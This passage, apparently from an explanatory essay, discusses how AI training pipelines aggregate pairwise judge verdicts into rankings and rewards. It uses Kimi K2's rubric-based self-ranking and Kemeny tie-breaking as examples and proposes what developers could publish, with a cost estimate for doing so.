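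During training, Kimi K2 ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. The Kimi K2 report describes the rubrics in more detail than the step from rankings to rewards. The rubrics favour clear, direct answers and forbid opening with a compliment or commenting on the answer's own quality. The report acknowledges that this may make the model sound confident even when a question is ambiguous. A similar disclosure about a cycle-breaking algorithm would be useful because it would show which answers the algorithm is likely to favour.

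These examples suggest that the rules are often public but their effects on different kinds of response are not. A rule can also become less visible when developers reuse it. A team that adds another team's published ranking function to its training pipeline may check that the function returns a ranking without asking how it breaks ties.

### What a developer could publish

The designer of medical imaging software can let doctors set the threshold. But users of a language model can't change the algorithm after training, so they depend on the developer to report what it did.

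A useful report would begin by describing how the pipeline collects verdicts, treats ties and converts the result into rewards. The developer could then score the same stored verdicts with several methods, as suggested earlier, and publish how often first place changes, how often a response's advantage changes sign, and what the affected responses have in common. Rerunning each method with different random tie-breaks would help distinguish changes caused by the method from those caused by chance.

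It would also help to ask the judge about each criterion separately, because the developer could then report which criteria lose when the software overrides a verdict. In the running example, D beats A on accuracy and harmlessness but loses on helpfulness, and the Kemeny order overrides D's win. If the same criterion lost across thousands of prompts, people could debate whether it should.

This would be cheap for small groups. Comparing all pairs in groups of four on three criteria takes 18 verdicts per prompt, or 180,000 for 10,000 prompts. At less than a cent each, the verdicts would cost under $1,800. If 2% of groups resembled the running example, the developer would have about 200 of them, enough to estimate to within about seven percentage points how often a given criterion loses.

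Rescoring can't show how the effects build up, because a model trained with a different method would have written different responses. To measure that, the developer would have to repeat the comparison on responses from later in training or train separate models.
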